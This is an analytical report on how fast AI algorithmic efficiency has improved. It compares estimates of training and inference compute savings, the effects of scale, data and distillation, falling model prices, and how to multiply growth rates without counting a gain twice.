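| AdamW | Adjusts the parameters (the optimiser) | 1.67 |

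The gains from the first four multiply to about 3.5. But when Gundlach and colleagues reverted all four at once, they found the modern transformer only 1.33 times as efficient as the old one, or 2.7 times by a different measure. They suspect that old components work badly in a modern model but reasonably well with each other. If so, combining the gains reported in separate papers will overstate progress.

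These small gains left most of the 22,000-fold improvement unexplained, so the team tested whether larger models gained more. They trained transformers and LSTMs (older recurrent networks) with between 1.6 million and 29 million parameters. Loss fell with an exponent of 0.093 for the modern transformer, 0.089 for the version with older components and 0.067 for the LSTM.

The transformer's exponent is 1.39 times the LSTM's, so its advantage grows with compute, C, as C^0.39. A thousandfold rise in compute multiplies the advantage by about 15. The experiments measured the start of this growth. In the paper's first version, the transformer's gain over the LSTM rose from 6.3 at about 10¹⁵ FLOP to 26 at about 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP.

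The two transformers have nearly equal exponents, so most of the improvements since 2017 seem to help small and large models about equally. Gundlach and colleagues treated the gain from these improvements as constant, but the small difference between the exponents, taken literally, would nearly double that gain over a millionfold rise in compute.

Chinchilla scaling is the other large scale-dependent gain. In 2020 a team led by Jared Kaplan had advised developers to spend most of any extra compute on larger models, with parameters growing as C^0.73 and training data as only C^0.27. The Chinchilla paper found that the two should grow about equally. The mistake costs little with a small budget and a great deal with a large one. The formula that Gundlach and colleagues derived gives these gains from correcting it:

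| Training compute (FLOP) | Gain from Chinchilla scaling |
|---|---|
| 10¹⁸ | 1.1 |
| 10²⁰ | 1.2 |
| 10²² | 3.4 |
| 10²⁴ | 18 |

At large budgets, these gains are far above the 1.25 to 1.6 in the published version of Ho and colleagues' study, but they come from a correction that only needs to be made once.

To get a total, the team extended the fitted curves to the compute that notable models used in 2023. They also added a factor of 2 from other papers for mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. The revised paper has a much lower total than the first version from November 2025:

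| Gain up to 2023 | First version | Revised version |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer, and Chinchilla scaling | 2,700 | about 1,300 (352 × 3.7) |
| Everything else in the tally | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| Total | 6,930 | 3,360 |
| Unexplained part of the 22,000 | 3.2 | 6.5 |

On a log scale, the two scale-dependent changes make up just under 90% of the total in both versions. The switch from LSTMs to transformers alone accounts for 72% of the revised total. Better data, better ways of splitting text into tokens and many small innovations may explain the remaining factor of 6.5.

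(Gundlach and colleagues date the 22,000-fold gain from 2012, while Ho and colleagues calculated it for the nine years from 2014. The total is unaffected, because every innovation in the tally came later. The yearly rate does change: 3,360-fold is 2.1 times a year over 11 years and 2.5 times over nine.)

### How far the experiments can be trusted

The final experiments took only three days on eight V100s. Anson Ho points out in a 2026 essay for Epoch AI that the LSTM runs used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, and that the first version of the paper extrapolated the results to 10²³. Extrapolating that far greatly magnifies small errors in the exponents. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the gap between the two exponents by 25% in either direction, while keeping the measured loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860.

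The comparison may also have been unfair to the LSTM. Researchers spent years learning how to train large transformers, but few have tried to scale up LSTMs. Turning off a technique called dropout cut the loss of a small LSTM from 6.5 to 5.9. Better settings for larger LSTMs could narrow the gap between the exponents.

So the figure of 3,360 is little more than an order-of-magnitude estimate. The broader finding, that the two scale-dependent changes provided most of the gain, is more reliable because it held across the whole range of exponents tested.

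Ho largely accepts this finding, even though it undercuts the usual reading of Ho's own study. Epoch AI had already warned in its 2024 summary of that study that innovations help by different amounts at different scales, and that the results don't apply directly to small training runs.

A reader of a 2026 blog post by Steven Byrnes, discussed below, made a good point in defense of Ho and colleagues. Their data includes models from different years that used similar amounts of compute, so if the later ones were no better, the equation should show no progress. But later models also tended to use more compute, so the equation can't separate the effects of date and compute well. It also assumes that a year of progress brings the same proportional gain at every scale, so it can't represent a gain that grows with compute.

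Some progress clearly doesn't come from scaling. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, an open model from 2025, scores much higher than GPT-3 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, with about the same training compute. Ho calculates that this implies an efficiency gain of 2 to 5 times a year. Ho notes that models improved during 2025 without much growth in training compute, and thinks better data explains this more easily than scale does. But developers can also raise MMLU scores by choosing training data that resembles the test, so the comparison can't show how much the learning methods themselves improved.

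### What remains after 2019

By 2019, leading developers already used transformers. The largest item in the tally therefore says nothing about what they have invented since.

Gundlach and colleagues show that the measured efficiency gain depends heavily on the baseline. For a series of modern mixture-of-experts transformers, each with more training compute than the last, the efficiency gain over an LSTM grows by 63% a year. The same models' gain over an ordinary transformer doesn't grow at all, assuming, as the paper does, that mixture-of-experts always gives a factor of 2.

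The first version of the paper estimated a 21,400-fold gain over LSTMs by 2025, with a factor of 846 from adopting transformers. That leaves a factor of about 25, much of it from Chinchilla scaling. If it all came after 2019, it equals 1.7 times a year. A threefold yearly gain would give a factor of 729 over the same six years.

The factor of 25 probably misses some gains. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) cites two studies that found much larger benefits from mixture-of-experts models, one of 7 times at 10²² FLOP and the other of 20 times at 10²⁰ FLOP. Their estimates are inconsistent, but both found that the benefit grows with compute. The factor of 25 also leaves out reasoning models, which by one estimate are equivalent to a tenfold increase in training compute.

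Data is the other big omission. Millidge's *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) makes the argument stated in its title. Developers have moved from barely filtered web pages to carefully selected and often AI-written text, and they pay billions of dollars for data. A later experiment, *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026), tested the claim for 2019 to 2025. It combined seven published model recipes, from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, with seven public text collections, roughly one of each per year. It trained the resulting models with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks.

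| Change from 2019 to 2025 | Total gain | Yearly factor |
|---|---|---|
| Newer model recipe | 3.7 | 1.24 |
| Newer data | 12 | 1.51 |
| Both together | about 15 | 1.57 |

Better data mattered about three times as much as better models. The combined gain is also far below the 44 that multiplying 3.7 by 12 would give, so the two overlap. (The essay describes them as mostly independent, because adding the separate effects explains 88% of the variation in scores. That is a weaker condition than the gains in compute multiplying in full.)

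A 15-fold gain is far below 729-fold, but there are good reasons to expect a low result from this experiment. The models were too small to benefit from many recent techniques, and the only data improvement tested was better selection of public web text, with no expert-written or AI-written material. Some techniques also mainly keep very large training runs from failing, which lets developers use more compute, and a small experiment can't measure that benefit.

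Larger models might gain less from better data, however, because they have more capacity to spare for bad text and can learn from a bigger, messier collection. Forethought cites a paper that found the benefit of filtering data shrinks as compute grows, until it is best not to filter.

Multiplied together, all these gains would exceed 729. Raising the mixture-of-experts factor from 2 to 7 increases the total from 25 to about 88, and a factor of 12 for data brings it to about 1,050. This assumes that every gain multiplies in full, which didn't happen in either set of experiments. A gain of several hundred since 2019 is possible for the largest models, but the published experiments support a gain closer to 15 to 100.

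### Amodei's guess and Byrnes's estimate

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in 2025 that AI companies regularly find "compute multipliers", most of them around 1.2 times, some around 2 times, and a very few around 10 times. In 2020, a team of his had put the yearly gain at 1.68 times, the figure from Hernandez and Brown's image study. He guessed that it had since risen to about 4 times.

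Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, found this hard to believe. At 4 times a year, seven years of work on language models would have produced a 16,000-fold gain. Byrnes counted the known improvements to the learning method since 2018, apart from the transformer itself and Chinchilla scaling:

| Improvement | Factor |
|---|---|
| Mixture-of-experts models | 2 to 3 |
| The small changes that Gundlach and colleagues studied | under 1.5 |
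| Newer techniques that they left out | about 2 |

The product is at most 9, which Byrnes rounds to "maybe 10×", or about 30% a year. Here are the estimates side by side, converted to the six years from 2019 to 2025:

| Estimate | What it covers | Yearly factor | Six-year gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | Compute for a fixed score on standard texts | 3 | 729 |
| Amodei | New methods and more efficient use of hardware | about 4 in 2025 | up to 4,096 |
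| Byrnes | The learning method, without the transformer or Chinchilla | about 1.3 | about 5 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, first version | As above, with Chinchilla | 1.7 | 25 |
| *Pretraining progress is mostly data* | Public models and data at small scale | 1.57 | 15 |

Several readers pointed out to Byrnes that Amodei gave the fourfold yearly rate for 2025, so the 4,096-fold total is an upper bound. Byrnes replied that the rate was unlikely to have been much lower in 2020, when more easy improvements remained. One reader answered that far more people now work on the problem.

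Much of the remaining disagreement is about what to count. Byrnes puts better data, longer inputs, reasoning training and hardware-specific programming in separate categories, but doesn't dispute that they matter. Amodei's description includes at least hardware-specific programming, and gains from that can overlap with gains that other estimates credit to chips.

Byrnes's number is also a rough one. By Byrnes's own account, the post was quick work by someone with no experience of training language models, and an earlier version gave 3 to 5 instead of 10. Another reader listed more than a dozen techniques in recent Chinese models that Gundlach and colleagues hadn't tested. One of these, the Muon optimiser, may be worth a factor of 2 by itself. (A co-author of Gundlach's replied that these came after 2023, where their study ends.)

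Public research may also miss what the leading companies know. The same reader compared Gopher, a DeepMind model from 2021, with two families of open models from 2023. Gopher reached the same scores on a test of common sense with about a tenth of the compute. Byrnes thinks this could be because DeepMind's data included about 20 times as much text from books. Whatever the reason, one developer was far ahead of others at the same date, and a count of published techniques would not have shown it.

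Amodei has seen Anthropic's unpublished work but offered no data. Readers can check Byrnes's count, though it covers only public methods. The experiments support a figure close to Byrnes's for the learning method alone. Neither they nor Byrnes's count rules out a total gain of threefold or fourfold a year at leading companies once data and reasoning are included.

### What happens if training compute stops growing

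Scale-dependent efficiency gains keep growing only while training compute grows. The gain from switching from LSTMs to transformers grows by a factor of 1.9 a year if compute grows fivefold a year, by 1.4 if compute grows 2.5-fold, and not at all if compute stays constant. A forecast that assumes slower growth in compute, perhaps because of limits on chip supply, should therefore also assume slower growth in measured efficiency.

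Forethought estimates the size of this effect from the first version of the Gundlach paper. With training compute held at 10¹⁸ FLOP, the gain from 2017 to 2025 falls from 21,400-fold to 155-fold, and the doubling time rises from about 7 months to about 13. Nearly all of the 155-fold gain comes from the transformer. Together, the other improvements counted give only about a threefold gain over the eight years at that scale.

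That doesn't prove progress would nearly stop if compute budgets stayed at today's level. Techniques that are useless in a small model may work well at that level. Reasoning training is a likely example. Developers reward a model for correct answers, so the training can't work if the model is too weak to produce any. Forethought suggests that each new level of compute opens up a new pool of ideas. If the pool at today's level is large and mostly unexplored, researchers could keep finding gains for years after budgets stopped growing.

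We can't determine the size of that pool from past efficiency gains. Those gains came while compute was growing, so they are weak evidence about a period when it isn't growing.

### The compute behind new ideas

Researchers need compute to find better methods as well as to use them. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) examines 36 innovations behind two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each one, it adds up the operations in the original paper's experiments and estimates the speed of the hardware.

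The original transformer paper needed only 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, on a machine with eight P100s. At the 60 cents per 10¹⁸ FLOP calculated earlier for an H100, that is $24 of chip use. But among innovations that needed significant compute, the number of operations used grew by a factor of 2.53 a year (95% interval 1.86 to 3.38), and hardware speed grew by a factor of 2.14 a year. Both grew faster than performance per dollar, so researchers were spending more even as computation got cheaper.

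If the trend continues, a typical innovation of this kind will need 10²⁴ FLOP in 2028, 25,000 times as much as the transformer needed. At the same price, that would still cost only about $600,000.

A strict limit on compute would still have allowed many of these discoveries. Barnett found that about half of the 36 needed no more operations than training GPT-2 did, and about half needed no more hardware than eight H100s. A quarter needed almost no operations because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics, which researchers could check without training a whole model.

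These figures probably understate how much compute research needs. They leave out the failed experiments that came before each success, the work after the first paper on an idea that showed it held up in large models, and unpublished methods at companies such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind. On the other hand, researchers with less compute would have used it more carefully.

Counting innovations also treats them all as equally valuable. Josephson, in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, reports work at the University of Chicago which suggests that the innovations that help most at large scale also need the most compute to find and validate.

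The formula for scale-dependent gains shows why. A new method with b/a = 1.2 might be only half as efficient as the old one at 10¹⁸ FLOP, and a researcher who tested it at that scale would reject it. At 10²⁴ FLOP, it would be about 8 times as efficient as the old one (0.5 × 10^(6 × 0.2)). Researchers also make the opposite error. Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, has said that many ideas look good at small scale and fail at large scale. Researchers can detect either error only by running large experiments.

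Barnett's results and Josephson's are therefore compatible. Researchers short of compute would still have ideas and make many small improvements, but they would find it much harder to recognise the few that matter most to a leading developer.

### More researchers and harder problems

Efficiency may also have improved quickly because research grew quickly. Economists and forecasters describe the link with a number r, the return to research. Each time the total amount of research ever done doubles, efficiency rises by a factor of 2^r.

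With r = 1, cumulative research effort must triple every year for efficiency to triple. With r = 2, it must grow by a factor of 1.7 each year. If yearly effort stays constant, the cumulative total grows by a smaller percentage each year. After ten years of constant effort, one more year adds 10% to the total, so with r = 1 efficiency rises by only 10% that year.

Published estimates of r range from below 1 to above 1, according to Epoch AI. They are also hard to interpret. Most assume that software improves threefold a year, so they would rise if the true rate were higher. But they also assume that all of the gain comes from research effort, so they would fall if much of it came from scaling up training runs.

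The evidence on whether researchers are running out of easy ideas is mixed. Better selection of web text was the largest gain in the 2019–2025 experiment, and it has a limit, because developers keep filtering the same web. But Millidge saw signs in 2025 that new methods were contributing more than in 2022–2024. These included reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding success), the Muon optimiser and bigger changes to model designs. Researchers also found at least one very large improvement, reasoning models, well after the transformer.

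### Whether AI speeds up the research

AI systems could supply more research effort than companies can get by hiring people. They already write much of the code. Epoch AI found that contributors to OpenAI's programming tool Codex completed very demanding pieces of code on about 8% of working days in the second quarter of 2026, up from 2% a year earlier.

Faster coding speeds up research only to the extent that coding was slowing it down. Suppose a project spends half its time on programming and half waiting for experiments to run. If AI makes the programming ten times as fast, the whole project takes 55% as long, a speed-up of only 1.8 times. Even if the programming took no time at all, the project would be only twice as fast.

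Google was automating parts of its own AI research and development by October 2026, when it released Gemini 4 Argon. According to 凤凰网's *布林称谷歌Gemini 4模型开始自助研发* (2026), Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) states that AI agents write most of the company's production code and fix bugs, but that people must still review code changes before submission.

Google's leaders sounded more excited. 凤凰网 also reports that co-founder Sergey Brin said the same month that development was accelerating and that models had begun to help build their successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement. In November, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called this process a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). He didn't claim it could run without people (Faisal,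 *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*, 2026).

None of these statements measures how much faster the research has become. AI can do a large share of the work on each new model while overall progress stays on its old trend, especially if the remaining work is harder or a shortage of chips delays experiments. The faster release schedule is also poor evidence of a speed-up. Google released four Gemini 4 models in the five weeks to 18 November, but a company can produce several versions quickly from shared research and training.

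To show that AI is speeding up software progress, Google DeepMind would have to show that the compute needed for a fixed result is falling faster than before. More capable models wouldn't be enough evidence, because capability also rises with training compute.

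## The cost of matching a result already reached

Catch-up efficiency is the fall in the compute or price needed to match a result that a stronger model has already reached. A follower can match an existing model for less by using the improved methods that a leading developer uses to build a model stronger than any before it.

Suppose a leader trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP, and a follower matches it a year later with 5 × 10²³ FLOP. Catch-up efficiency has risen 20-fold. Some of the follower's saving may come from copying the leader, so the leader can't necessarily use another 10²⁵ FLOP to build a model that would previously have needed 2 × 10²⁶.

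Catch-up progress is also easier to measure than progress at the frontier. Scher (2025) explains in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* that an analyst needs only each model's release date, test scores and training compute. To measure frontier progress, the analyst has to estimate how good a model the old methods would have produced with an amount of training compute that nobody used with them.

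### Why followers gain more than leaders

In distillation, a developer trains a small model (the student) to imitate a larger one (the teacher). Ordinary text shows the student only which token came next. The teacher can give a probability for every possible next token, or write out complete answers, so the student learns more from each example.

DistilBERT, an early case from Anson Ho's essay for Epoch AI, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 3% of the training compute. By the usual measure, which leaves out the compute used to train the teacher, this is roughly a 33-fold gain. Training both models took 3% more compute than training the teacher alone, so distillation saves training compute only if the developer needed the teacher anyway or distils many students from it.

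The leading developer has no stronger model to distill from. If its largest training run so far used 10²⁵ FLOP, distillation can help it match that result with less compute, but can't help it get a better result from another 10²⁵ FLOP.

Synthetic data, or text written by AI models, gives followers a similar advantage because a strong model can write problems and solutions to train a weaker one. Leaders also benefit, though less directly. Byrnes notes in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* that developers can distil long thinking into short thinking by training a model to give quickly the answers that an existing model reached slowly. Curated data, selected for quality by people or AI models, helps anyone who can pay for it. Followers gain more when a leader's model does the selecting or when the leader has published what works.

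Developers can sometimes catch up with competitors without copying them. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) describes three design changes that helped the Chinese developer DeepSeek overtake Meta's Llama 3 with a tenth of the training compute.

### Falling prices

Catch-up is most visible in the prices that companies charge to run their models. Epoch AI collected prices and scores on six benchmarks up to early 2025. For each record score, it listed the models that matched the score at a new lowest price, then fitted a line to the logarithms of those prices. Prices fell by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, with a median of 50. Three of the trends show where this range comes from (GPQA Diamond is a set of PhD-level science questions, and prices are per million tokens):

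| Result to match | First price | Last price | Time between | Total fall | Fitted yearly fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo on MMLU | $2.00 | $0.07 | 19 months | 29 times | 9 times |
| GPT-4 on GPQA Diamond | $37.50 | $0.12 | 21 months | 310 times | 40 times |
| GPT-4o on GPQA Diamond | $7.50 | $0.12 | 7 months | 63 times | about 900 times |

The 900-fold annual price fall is a seven-month trend with four data points, extended to a full year; no price fell that much in a year. The figure also depends heavily on one model, Microsoft's Phi 4, which scored 53%, the same as GPT-4o, on a test with a standard error of about three points. Without Phi 4, the same method gives a fall of about 150-fold a year. The Phi models are well known for training on synthetic data, so the stronger models that generate such data probably contributed a lot to this extreme price fall.

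Prices fall much more slowly when performance isn't held fixed. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) found that token prices halved every 1.10 years for economy models and every 1.55 years for mid-tier ones, or fell by factors of about 1.9 and 1.6 a year. These prices don't account for improvements in the models within each tier.

Epoch AI didn't estimate how much each cause contributed to the falls, but its data can be used to make a rough estimate for one case. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, cost $60 in November 2021. In September 2024, a 3-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 scored higher on MMLU and cost $0.08, 750 times less.

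| Cause | Factor |
|---|---|
| Smaller model (175 billion to 3 billion parameters) | 58 |
| Cheaper hardware, at 1.3 times a year | 2.1 |
| Profit margins, software for running models, and everything else | 6 |

This assumes that the cost per token is proportional to the number of parameters. On a log scale, the smaller model accounts for about 60% of the fall. The last row is harder to divide because OpenAI cut GPT-3's own price to $20 in September 2022, and outsiders can't tell how much of that cut came from a lower margin and how much from more efficient software. Epoch AI found no clear evidence that falling margins explained the price drops.

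### Removing margins and hardware

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, tried to isolate the software part. They took archived prices from April 2024 to November 2025 and multiplied them by the number of tokens each model used on a benchmark. This gives the cost of the whole test, which matters because a reasoning model can be cheap per token and still expensive per answer. For GPQA Diamond they had 138 prices for 93 models. They then fitted:

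ln(cost of the test) = β₀ + β₁ × ln(p / (1 − p)) + β₂ × date in years

Here p is the share of correct answers. At a fixed score, the cost falls by a factor of e^(−β₂) each year. The main estimates leave out any model that an earlier one had beaten on both score and cost.

To remove the effect of competition on margins, they repeated the calculation with open models alone. Anyone can download an open model and sell access to it, so its price should stay close to the cost of running it. An earlier analysis, *How fast is algorithmic progress in AI inference*, also found that prices fell more slowly and more evenly for open models. Finally, they divided the result by the yearly fall in hardware costs.

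| Best-value models | GPQA Diamond (90% interval) | AIME, a maths test (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| All models | 5.3 (2.4 to 11.5) | 11.7 (5.3 to 25.9) |
| Open models | 4.6 (2.2 to 9.6) | 4.7 (1.9 to 11.3) |
| Open models, after hardware | 3.2 (1.5 to 6.8) | 3.3 (1.4 to 7.9) |

The claim that software makes inference three times as efficient each year comes from the last row, but the figure should be slightly higher. The calculation treated an estimated 30% annual rise in hardware performance per dollar as a 30% cut in the cost of a computation, when it is a 23% cut. Correcting this gives factors of 3.5 and 3.6.

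The choice of models affects the estimate more. When all open models are included, not just the best-value ones, the cost of reaching a given GPQA score falls only 1.2-fold a year, less than hardware alone should have achieved. Gundlach and colleagues reasonably reply that many developers have other goals, such as speed. The threefold figure therefore describes the best deals available to a buyer who cares only about these tests.

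Their estimate of margins is less convincing. Dividing the first row by the second gives a yearly effect of 1.15 on GPQA and 2.5 on AIME. But a company charges the same price per token whichever test a customer runs, so falling margins can't easily explain such a large difference. Closed models may have improved faster at maths.

These rates are far below Epoch AI's median of 50, which Gundlach and colleagues attribute to their larger sample, use of whole-test costs and later starting date. The date is a weak explanation, because Epoch AI found the fastest falls after January 2024. Whole-test costs matter mostly for reasoning models, which Epoch AI excluded. The level of performance probably explains more. Gundlach and colleagues found that costs fell 31-fold a year in the highest band of GPQA scores, compared with 1.7-fold in the lowest.

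### Why the two threefold figures differ in meaning

Ho and colleagues also found a threefold yearly gain, but they measured the compute needed to train a model. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) treats the two figures as agreeing and averages them with two other training estimates to get a gain of about 2.5 times a year.

The agreement is mostly a coincidence. Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes about 6ND operations, while running it takes about 2N per token. If developers keep D proportional to N, as the Chinchilla rule recommends, training compute is proportional to N². Cutting training compute threefold therefore makes the model only √3, or about 1.7, times smaller, and each token 1.7 times cheaper to run. Under this rule, a threefold fall in running costs would require a ninefold fall in training compute.

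Developers also deliberately train small models on much more text than the rule recommends, because the later savings on inference make up for the cost of the extra training. According to a 2023 analysis that Tadepalli cites, a developer can cut inference compute about tenfold by using 10 to 100 times as much training compute.

Byrnes thinks distillation is the main cause of the threefold fall in inference costs. As the best models improve, so do the small models trained on their outputs, which then reach scores that used to require a large model. Byrnes offers no measurement, but the explanation fits the faster price falls at high scores, where the strongest models to distill from have only recently appeared. The threefold figure includes gains from distillation, since Gundlach and colleagues removed only the effects of margins and hardware.

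### Estimates from capability scores

Some studies measure the training compute needed to match a capability score instead of perplexity. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* puts 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale by fitting:

score = σ(α × (C − D))

C is the model's capability, D the benchmark's difficulty and α how sharply scores rise with capability. The function σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 100%. Models that took several tests link the easy benchmarks to the hard ones. The second step relates capability to training compute F:

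C = k × ln F + b

Better methods raise b. If b rises by Δb in a year, developers need e^(Δb/k) times less compute for the same capability. The estimates were Δb = 0.297 and k = 0.168, so the compute needed fell by a factor of about 5.9 each year.

The main weakness of the estimate is k, which comes from only 12 models in three Llama families. Using one family at a time gives 4, 5 or 20 times a year, and the full range is 1 to 50. The main estimate leaves out distilled models, but including them makes little difference, giving about 5 times a year. This is only weak evidence that distillation is unimportant, because developers often don't disclose when they use it.

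Scher used a simpler method with data from 2023 to 2025, taking training compute from Epoch AI and capability from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. For each threshold on the index, Scher drew a line through the models that had reached it with less compute than any before them. The median slope was a 16-fold fall in compute per year, and a weighted average was about 60-fold. Considering other studies as well, Scher estimates a 20-fold fall per year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200.

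The higher figure depends on one threshold, for which the compute required appeared to fall 30,000-fold a year. Leaving it out lowers the weighted average from 57 to 25. In the comments, a critic attributed the high figure to Grok 3 and Llama 3.1, whose developers had used enormous amounts of compute. Scher removed both models and still got an average of 44 and a median of 16. The critic withdrew that objection but still considered the method unreliable. Their forecasts were close. The critic expected the least compute needed to match a recent DeepSeek model to fall roughly 13-fold in a year, and Scher expected it to fall 20-fold.

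| Estimate | What it holds fixed | What falls | Yearly factor | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | Perplexity | Training compute | 3 | 1.5 to 64 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Combined capability score | Training compute | 6 | 1 to 50 |
| Scher | Average of ten benchmarks | Training compute | 20 | 2 to 200 (80%) |
| Gundlach and colleagues | GPQA score | Running cost, after hardware | 3.2 | 1.5 to 6.8 (90%) |
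| Epoch AI | Score on one of six benchmarks | Price per token | 50 | 9 to 900 (all trends) |

The capability estimates exceed the perplexity estimate partly because they include some gains from training after the main run, such as reasoning training. Developers also choose data that resembles the benchmarks, which can raise scores much more than it improves the prediction of ordinary text. In addition, a distilled model's training compute doesn't include the compute used to train its teacher model.

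Scher's method adds a bias because it selects the model with the lowest compute at each threshold, so any model whose compute Epoch AI has underestimated is likely to set the trend. Differences between companies can also look like progress. Anson Ho's essay gives the example of GPT-5, which matched Grok 4 a month later with about a fifth of the compute. Extended to a year, that would be a gain of 5¹², or about 240 million times, which is far faster than anyone thinks methods improved.

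These differences strongly affect how soon others can match a leading model. A developer with a hundredth of the leader's compute needs ln 100 / ln g years to match today's best model, where g is the yearly catch-up factor. That is 4.2 years at g = 3, 2.6 years at g = 6 and 1.5 years at g = 20.

### Reasoning models and the cost of each answer

Reasoning training can greatly reduce the training compute needed to reach a given score, but each answer then takes more compute because the model writes much more before giving it. Scher compared two models from the Chinese company Alibaba, Qwen2.5-72B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, which was released about seven and a half months later. The newer model scored higher with about a tenth of the training compute, but it was more expensive to run because it wrote many more tokens at a similar price per token.

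Longer thinking doesn't explain the whole saving in training compute, since the two models performed about equally even before the training that turns them into assistants. But a study that counts only training compute would record the full tenfold gain and miss the extra compute that longer thinking uses.

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) applies the term algorithmic efficiency to running a model as well as to training it. For reasoning models, the two have to go together:

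compute per answer = training compute / number of answers + inference compute per answer

An older model might take 10²⁵ FLOP to train and use 10¹⁴ FLOP per answer, while a reasoning model with the same score takes 10²⁴ to train and uses 10¹⁵ per answer. The reasoning model needs less total compute up to 10 billion answers, and more after that. A service with a billion users would reach that point in a week if each user asked ten questions.

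Training compute alone is the right measure of who can build a model with a certain ability. Scher argues that running costs rarely matter for dangerous abilities, citing a study in which AI systems produced working cyberattacks for about $24 each. But working out whether AI can do a job more cheaply than a person, or how many AI workers a data centre can support, requires counting inference. OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task when it ran its o3 model at high effort on ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles.

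Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the best model on a benchmark rose 3- to 18-fold a year, even as matching older results became cheaper. With the cost of the test held fixed, best-value models improved about half as fast on GPQA Diamond, but the effect was much smaller on the maths and software tests.

Reasoning models are also using fewer tokens to reach the same result. gu-log's *AI Inference Costs Drop 5-10x Every Year* (2026), a summary of an Epoch AI analysis, compares two OpenAI models that each solved about 27% of a set of university-level maths problems. In April 2025, o4-mini used 43 million tokens, and in December GPT-5.2 used 5 million, almost nine times fewer. The saving in compute could be larger or smaller, because it also depends on the models' sizes, which OpenAI doesn't publish.

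### How long followers can keep catching up

Epoch AI found that the best open models that can run on a consumer GPU have so far trailed frontier models by a year or less.

The savings tend to shrink as a result gets older. The lowest price for matching GPT-3 on MMLU fell from $60 in November 2021 to $0.13 in April 2024, or about 13-fold a year. It then fell about twofold a year, to $0.07 in February 2025. Once a model with a few billion parameters can match the result, developers can't make it much smaller. Other factors also affect the rate. When Epoch AI dropped all data from before 2024, its median rate of price decline rose from 50-fold to 200-fold a year, even though many of the results were already old.

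Leaders can make copying harder by restricting access. Scher mentions a report that Anthropic stopped OpenAI employees from using its Claude models. But a company that sells a model to the public gives followers answers to learn from.

If leaders stopped releasing stronger models, followers could still use distillation to match the last one and then make smaller copies of it, but they would then have no stronger model to learn from. Savings from better designs and data selection could continue. Nobody knows how much of today's catch-up rate comes from these savings rather than from distillation, because developers rarely say which models they copied. A forecast in which leaders slow down should therefore assume that catch-up eventually slows too.

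## Combining the rates without counting a gain twice

Forecasters multiply the growth rates for chips, supply and software to estimate how much more AI developers can do each year. The answer is right only if each gain appears in just one of the rates. For a single training run, the full product is:

effective compute = chips × speed per chip × utilisation × time × algorithmic efficiency

The first four terms give the number of operations the chips carry out, which was about 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP in the earlier example of 10,000 H100s running for 26 days at 40% utilisation. If the developer's methods are three times as efficient as those of a chosen base year, effective compute is 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

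Growth rates multiply in the same way. Epoch AI fitted a separate trend to three of the terms for the largest training runs since 2018:

| Term | Yearly factor | 80% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 1.69 | 1.50 to 1.91 |
| Speed per chip | 1.41 | 1.36 to 1.48 |
| Training time | 1.53 | 1.37 to 1.71 |

These multiply to 3.6, somewhat below the 4.2 that Epoch AI found by fitting training compute directly, because developers don't disclose every term for every model. Utilisation seems to have grown by a factor of about 1.1 a year, but Epoch AI had figures for only 22 models and left it out.

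### Multiplying chip speed by stock growth

The most common mistake is to multiply growth in chip speed (1.35 or 1.6 times a year) by growth in Nvidia's installed stock (2.3 times a year). This counts gains in speed twice, because the stock is already the number of chips multiplied by their speed. It raises the annual growth rate from 2.3 times to 3.1 or 3.7 times, and overstates the growth in computing power from 2019 to 2025 by a factor of 6 or 17.

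Dean avoids counting a gain twice in his forecast for AI 2027. He multiplies 1.35 for chip efficiency by 1.65 for chip production to get the growth of the stock, about 2.25.

However, the stock figure does leave out part of the 1.6. Epoch AI counted every chip at its 16-bit speed, so a developer who switched from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers gained up to another factor of 2. A forecaster can include that factor, but only once. A factor of 2 spread over six years is 1.12 times a year.

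The same mistake is possible with prices. Computing power sold equals spending multiplied by performance per dollar. The largest cloud companies' investment has grown about 70% a year, and performance per dollar has grown 49% a year since 2023. Together they give 1.7 × 1.49 = 2.5, the same as Epoch AI's growth rate for computing power sold. Multiplying that 2.5 by 1.49 again would count cheaper chips twice. (The exact match is partly luck, since investment also pays for buildings and power equipment.)

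### The product for 2019 to 2025

For the world as a whole, the installed stock replaces the number of chips and their speed. Time drops out because chips in service can run all year, and utilisation drops out if it stays constant. Growth in effective compute is then stock growth multiplied by growth in algorithmic efficiency:

| Case | Stock | Algorithmic efficiency | Product per year | 2019 to 2025 |
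|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 2.1 | 2 | 4.2 | 5,500 times |
| Middle | 2.3 | 3 | 6.9 | 108,000 times |
| High | 2.5 | 6 | 15 | 11 million times |

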